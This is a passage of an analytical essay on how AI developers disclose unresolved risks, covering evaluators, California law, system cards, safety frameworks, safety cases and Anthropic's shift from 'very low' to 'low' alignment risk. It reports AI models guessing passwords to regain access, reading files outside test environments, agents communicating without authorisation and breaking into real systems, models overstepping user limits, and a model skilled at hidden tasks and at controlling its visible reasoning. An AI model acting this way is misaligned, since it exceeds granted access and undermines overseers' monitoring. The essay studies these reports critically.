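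| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Model evaluations and attempts to make models misbehave, under an agreement still in progress | Less freedom than METR has |

METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. This improves on its earlier agreement, which would have let Anthropic veto METR's review of the February risk report. Getting this change was difficult; Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

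Payment is a harder problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Financial auditing provides a precedent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit.

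Even an evaluator that covers its own costs needs the company to choose it and give it access. The ambulance company could reduce this problem by paying the city a fixed fee and letting the city choose the tester. No public body chooses the AI companies' evaluators this way, and the companies can end their arrangements with the evaluators.

Companies can also easily deliver less than they pledged. Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. An outsider can make that criticism only because the promise was specific.

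Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has forbidden developers of the most advanced AI models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. As written, this covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance. The state's attorney general enforces the law with public money, and the company doesn't control what comes out in court.

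The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, though, and Anthropic's share sale raised about 80,000 times that. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that calls a risk "very low" on thin evidence, and believes it, will probably avoid a penalty. It would be more likely to face one if it reported results from a test it had never run.

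Investors may be a bigger threat to Anthropic than the attorney general. Now that its shares trade publicly, shareholders could sue over a misleading essay or interview, as Merck's shareholders did over its statements about Vioxx. This gives executives a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to say less or to hedge with "could" and "may".

Anyone who sues will need to show what the company knew when it spoke. The California law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, so evidence might come out while it can still prevent harm. Scolnick's email about Vioxx became public only in November 2004, more than four years after he wrote it and about a month after the drug was withdrawn from sale.

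## What AI developers say about their unsolved problems

Regulators and outside evaluators can check only what a company has claimed, so it matters what AI developers write about the dangers they haven't removed. Readers need to know what risk remains, how sure the developer is and what it didn't test. They also need to be able to find this information without specialist knowledge.

### Two system cards from Anthropic

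Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. Each card is about 200 pages long and begins with a summary of three or four pages.

In the July summary, Anthropic rated "alignment risk" as very low. This is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a way that helps cause a catastrophe. The full rating, on page 32, is "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview", a model from that spring. The summary omits that the risk had already gone up once. It also omits Anthropic's statement on page 13 that its safeguards make the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible".

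Anthropic said clearly, though only on page 15, that it did not run sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help with these weapons from Opus 5, or trials with human volunteers. It said it skipped these tests because Opus 5 is no more capable in this area than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

That reason holds only if the comparison between the models is sound. In automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower partly because of a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs. In the other, it delivered none and stopped responding for the last eight hours.

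Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no smart user would let a model waste eight hours of an expensive study without stepping in. His objection is reasonable, because the concern is what a determined expert could get out of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't run the experiment at scale, and three runs are weak support for skipping trials with people.

A developer's summary can also leave out the caveats in an outside opinion. In its September summary, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with" its own view of how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR did conclude that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR had the model for only ten working days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. It also stated in a footnote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about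 compliance with any specific threshold". Someone who read only the summary would probably assume that METR had checked the rating.

According to both summaries, misbehaviour such as attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses during Anthropic's own use of the models. Neither summary gives the number of responses, so readers can't work out how many cases there were. A million responses could include almost 100 cases. An example on page 33 of the July card is more informative than the percentage. After a service accidentally logged out a test version of Opus 5, the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

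The September summary is franker than the July one. Its first page includes the change from "very low" to "low" and the reason for it. Anthropic also reported that an outside tester had caught the model reading files outside its test environment, and that some results were "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Anthropic put these uncomfortable disclosures at the front of the document, where a journalist could find them all in ten minutes.

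A resident of the third city would still struggle with either summary, because both use labels such as "CB-1" without fully explaining them. To find out why Anthropic called the risk "very low" in July, she would also have to read two earlier documents. In one of them, a risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had warned that it would need to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low, and it should have repeated that warning beside the July rating.

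### Frameworks that hide the hard problems

System cards apply a developer's safety framework to a particular model, so a gap in the framework tends to reappear in the card. In April 2025 Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the frameworks of five companies. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but gave their own views. They wanted each company to estimate four things:

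- the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability
- the chance that a model has such a capability and nobody detects it
- the chance that the company can't provide adequate safeguards
- the risk that remains after it has applied all the safeguards it has

None of the frameworks includes a method for producing these estimates. Collman and colleagues compare the problem to crossing a minefield. The companies had plans to avoid the mines they could detect, and some were working on better detectors, but they had almost no plan for mines they couldn't yet detect.

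Collman and colleagues printed quotations with the missing words in braces to show what the original wording hid. For example, Google DeepMind had described its approach to models that "pose risks of severe harm through misuse", and they changed this to models that "{we assess to} pose risks". The added words matter because tests can show that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask.

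The same test works on newer documents. In the body of the July card, Anthropic wrote, "We assess that Claude Opus 5 does not cross" its threshold for automating AI research. The summary, which far more people will read, leaves out "We assess that".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind sometimes acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework to test against the worst case "we know of", and Google DeepMind wrote of the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. Collman and colleagues considered the quoted wording an improvement, but asked what the companies were doing about dangers they hadn't thought of.

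Their best example of a gap was Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI. In 2025 the company left this risk out of its commitments because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". In the same framework, it promised to make a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any substantial threat, which would be hard to do while leaving out a threat because it was poorly understood.

By September 2026 Anthropic was testing whether its models could run a campaign to influence people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people, so readers still couldn't tell how large the risk was.

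Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical estimates of risk, even if these are guesses, and they mention that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. They expect honest estimates to show that AI development is unacceptably dangerous. They are not neutral, since they think building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Developers who publish guesses would also need to give a wide range and admit that the knowledge behind them is weak, or the figures could mislead people, as those in the 1975 reactor study did.

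Late in 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that every company had done poorly at defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies' overall scores, based on 65 criteria, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be due to scientific difficulty, since at least one competitor had already done better on each point. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks.

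Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Collman and colleagues had noticed one such change. In an early version of its framework, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, but it left the promise out of a later version.

The biggest change since then is that Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, which cover all its models and give an overall rating. Mowshowitz was sceptical at first, but decided he had been wrong because the August report revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. The ratings are still words rather than numbers, so a reader can see that "low" is worse than "very low" but not by how much.

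### What a safety case would record

Safety cases are a standard way for engineers in older industries to set out what remains dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems now use them too.

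The ambulance company's safety case would begin with a claim, such as "The software is safe enough to sort emergency calls in the third city." Smaller claims would support it, and each would need evidence and an explanation of why the evidence is enough. The company would also keep a record of every hazard it knows about:

| Hazard | Safeguard | What remains | Who accepts it | When to review it |
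|---|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent call goes into the slow queue | Retrained software | About 1 urgent call in 1,000 | The city's head of emergency services | After 30 misplaced calls in a year |
| The software misjudges slurred speech | A human takes these calls | A longer wait for some callers | The city's head of emergency services | When the number of dispatchers changes |
| The software misjudges local accents | None yet | Unknown | Nobody yet | After tests with local callers |

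The last row is the most useful because someone with the power to stop the launch must either sign for the unknown risk or refuse to. With a leaflet, the company could mention accents and launch anyway.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open. The armed forces later made named senior officers personally responsible for deciding whether such risks were tolerable. In the nuclear industry, operators write the safety case and an independent regulator can refuse permission.

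AI developers are vaguer about who decides to accept the remaining risk. In the 2025 framework that Collman and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind left the decision on a safety case to "the appropriate corporate governance body". Neither of Anthropic's summaries names a person who accepted the remaining risk. An outsider who thinks a company took too great a risk needs to know whom to ask.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. A typical AI safety case begins when the model is nearly ready for release. The developer tests it, finds nothing too alarming, and argues that it is safe. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests at the end are only part of the argument. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely confirms a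 decision somebody has already made.

AI developers can't fully copy engine makers, because nobody designs a model's abilities one part at a time. But they can record the decisions they make, such as which dangerous material to remove from the training data, and say how much each decision reduced the risk.

Anthropic's August risk report comes fairly close to a safety case on misalignment. The company listed ways a model might do catastrophic harm, then used a series of numbered claims to argue that the risk was low. The most important claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Several other claims depend on it, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if a model couldn't have concealed it.

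In the September card, Anthropic reassessed these claims for its new model, Mythos 5.1, which had done better than any earlier Anthropic model on a test of completing hidden tasks. That result counts against the claim about hiding, but the company decided that the claim was not significantly weaker, partly because it had improved its monitoring. Critics may think this judgment was too lenient, but they can at least see which step of the reasoning to dispute.

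A safety case should also cover the chance that a safeguard isn't working, because someone who reads that a model has filters will assume they are always on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. An access route to some of its models stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out, and nobody took customer data or copied the models.

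### Announcing a failure

Developers also have to explain particular failures, usually in a much shorter document. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. OpenAI named a specific fault and gave up a release because of it, which makes the warning easier to believe.

However, "did not reliably" could describe a model that oversteps its limits in one task out of three or one in ten thousand. OpenAI could have said how many tasks it tested, how often the model overstepped, what the worst case was, and what result would allow a release. If it releases a later version without publishing such a standard, nobody outside the company will know whether the model has improved or the company has become less strict.

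Incident notices also need dates. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic in August and was dissatisfied with the reply. His office's follow-up letter cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had noticed in late May that its agents were communicating without authorisation. Nobody escalated this, and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A company in this position could truthfully answer the question "When did you find out?" with either the day an employee first saw something odd or the day somebody in charge understood it. If the company gives only the later date, it will seem to have acted faster than it did. A good notice would give both dates, along with the date of the incident and the date the company told the people affected.

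Casar also asked Anthropic what it still didn't know about each of its incidents. That is a good question for any developer, because a company can't answer it with a general assurance. His request that Anthropic commit to guardrails that guarantee "no recurrence" was less reasonable. No developer can honestly promise that, so Anthropic should decline and explain what risk would remain.

### From "very low" to "low"

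Anthropic's change of rating is a good worked example because it is easy to describe misleadingly. On 30 July, six days after the Opus 5 card came out, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were being tested on their hacking skills, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

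Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the new rating on 14 August, and Anthropic repeated it in the September card. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the incidents had made it less certain. The Next Web concludes that Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence.

The chance of a catastrophe includes the chance that Anthropic's argument is wrong. That argument relies heavily on the company noticing when its models misbehave, and it didn't notice these break-ins for months. The incidents are therefore evidence about how much Anthropic knows, and they can justify a higher risk rating even if the models are no more dangerous than anyone thought in July.

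A company that wanted to keep the public calm might write:

> We test all our models extensively for safety. Our monitoring has found no overtly malicious behaviour, and we assess the risk of a catastrophe as low. We recently adjusted this rating out of caution, although our evidence still supports a lower one.

Almost all of this is accurate, but it would reassure people too much. They wouldn't learn that the models had broken into anything, or that the rating had worsened from "very low" to "low". Without knowing the earlier rating, they would probably take "low" as good news. The writer has also dropped "probably" from Anthropic's view that its evidence supports the earlier rating.

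A critic who wanted to frighten people might write:

Anthropic says its AI is now more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it no longer calls the risk "very low". Its models escaped onto the internet and hacked real organisations, and the company didn't notice for months.

The break-ins and the delay are real, but "escaped" is wrong because a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. "More likely" suggests that somebody measured an increase in the danger, and "nobody knows" suggests complete ignorance when some of the answer is known. Readers also wouldn't learn that the new rating is "low".

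The evidence supports something more like this, written as if by Anthropic in September:

> We have raised our rating of the risk that our AI models act against our intentions and help to cause a catastrophe from "very low" in July to "low". We based the July rating on tests of the models' behaviour and monitoring of their use inside our company. Since then, we have disclosed three incidents in which models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told they were in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute has also reported that one of our models took unauthorised actions online during its own tests. We have not finished studying these incidents, so we don't yet know what they imply about how the models behave elsewhere. Both ratings are judgements, and we changed ours because we are less sure than we were, not because we measured an increase in danger. Some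 researchers think AI developers understand their models too poorly to justify such confidence. We will raise the rating again if an investigation finds that a model recognised a system as real and carried on, or pursued a goal that nobody had given it. We will consider lowering it only when the investigations are complete and have found neither.

The paragraph begins with both ratings so readers can see whether the risk has risen or fallen. It explains the risk in plain words because few people know what "misalignment" means. A range of probabilities would be better than "low", which people will interpret differently, but only Anthropic could supply an honest one.

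The sentence about tests and monitoring states what the July rating relied on. It leaves out how the monitoring works, because those details could help someone get around it. The company could link the sentence to the relevant pages of the system card, where specialists can look for missing tests.

The two sentences on the incidents give the number of break-ins and name an outside body that readers can consult. They also mention the simulation, which makes the models' behaviour in the three break-ins less worrying. The simulation doesn't help explain the British incident, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the paragraph treats that incident separately.

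Anthropic left the British incident out of its assessment of the three break-ins, and on 31 August it was still analysing all of them. It has also given METR access to staff and records for an investigation of the break-ins lasting at least eight weeks. Saying only "We are investigating" would be true, but it wouldn't tell readers what the investigation might change.

The sentence about certainty calls the ratings judgements, so people won't assume they are based on a count of catastrophes. It also gives the reason for the change, which keeps people from thinking that the models suddenly became more dangerous. Anthropic could add that it thinks the old rating was probably still justified, as long as it keeps the word "probably".

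The researchers who disagree include Collman and colleagues, and a published version should name them and link to their argument.

The last two sentences are suggestions, since Anthropic would have to decide what would change its rating. They distinguish a model that mistakes a real system for a simulated one from a model that knows the system is real and carries on, which would be much more worrying. It may be hard to tell which happened, because investigators have to rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, and Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what it writes there. Anthropic should let METR make that judgement and publish it, because the company has an interest in concluding that its models were merely confused.
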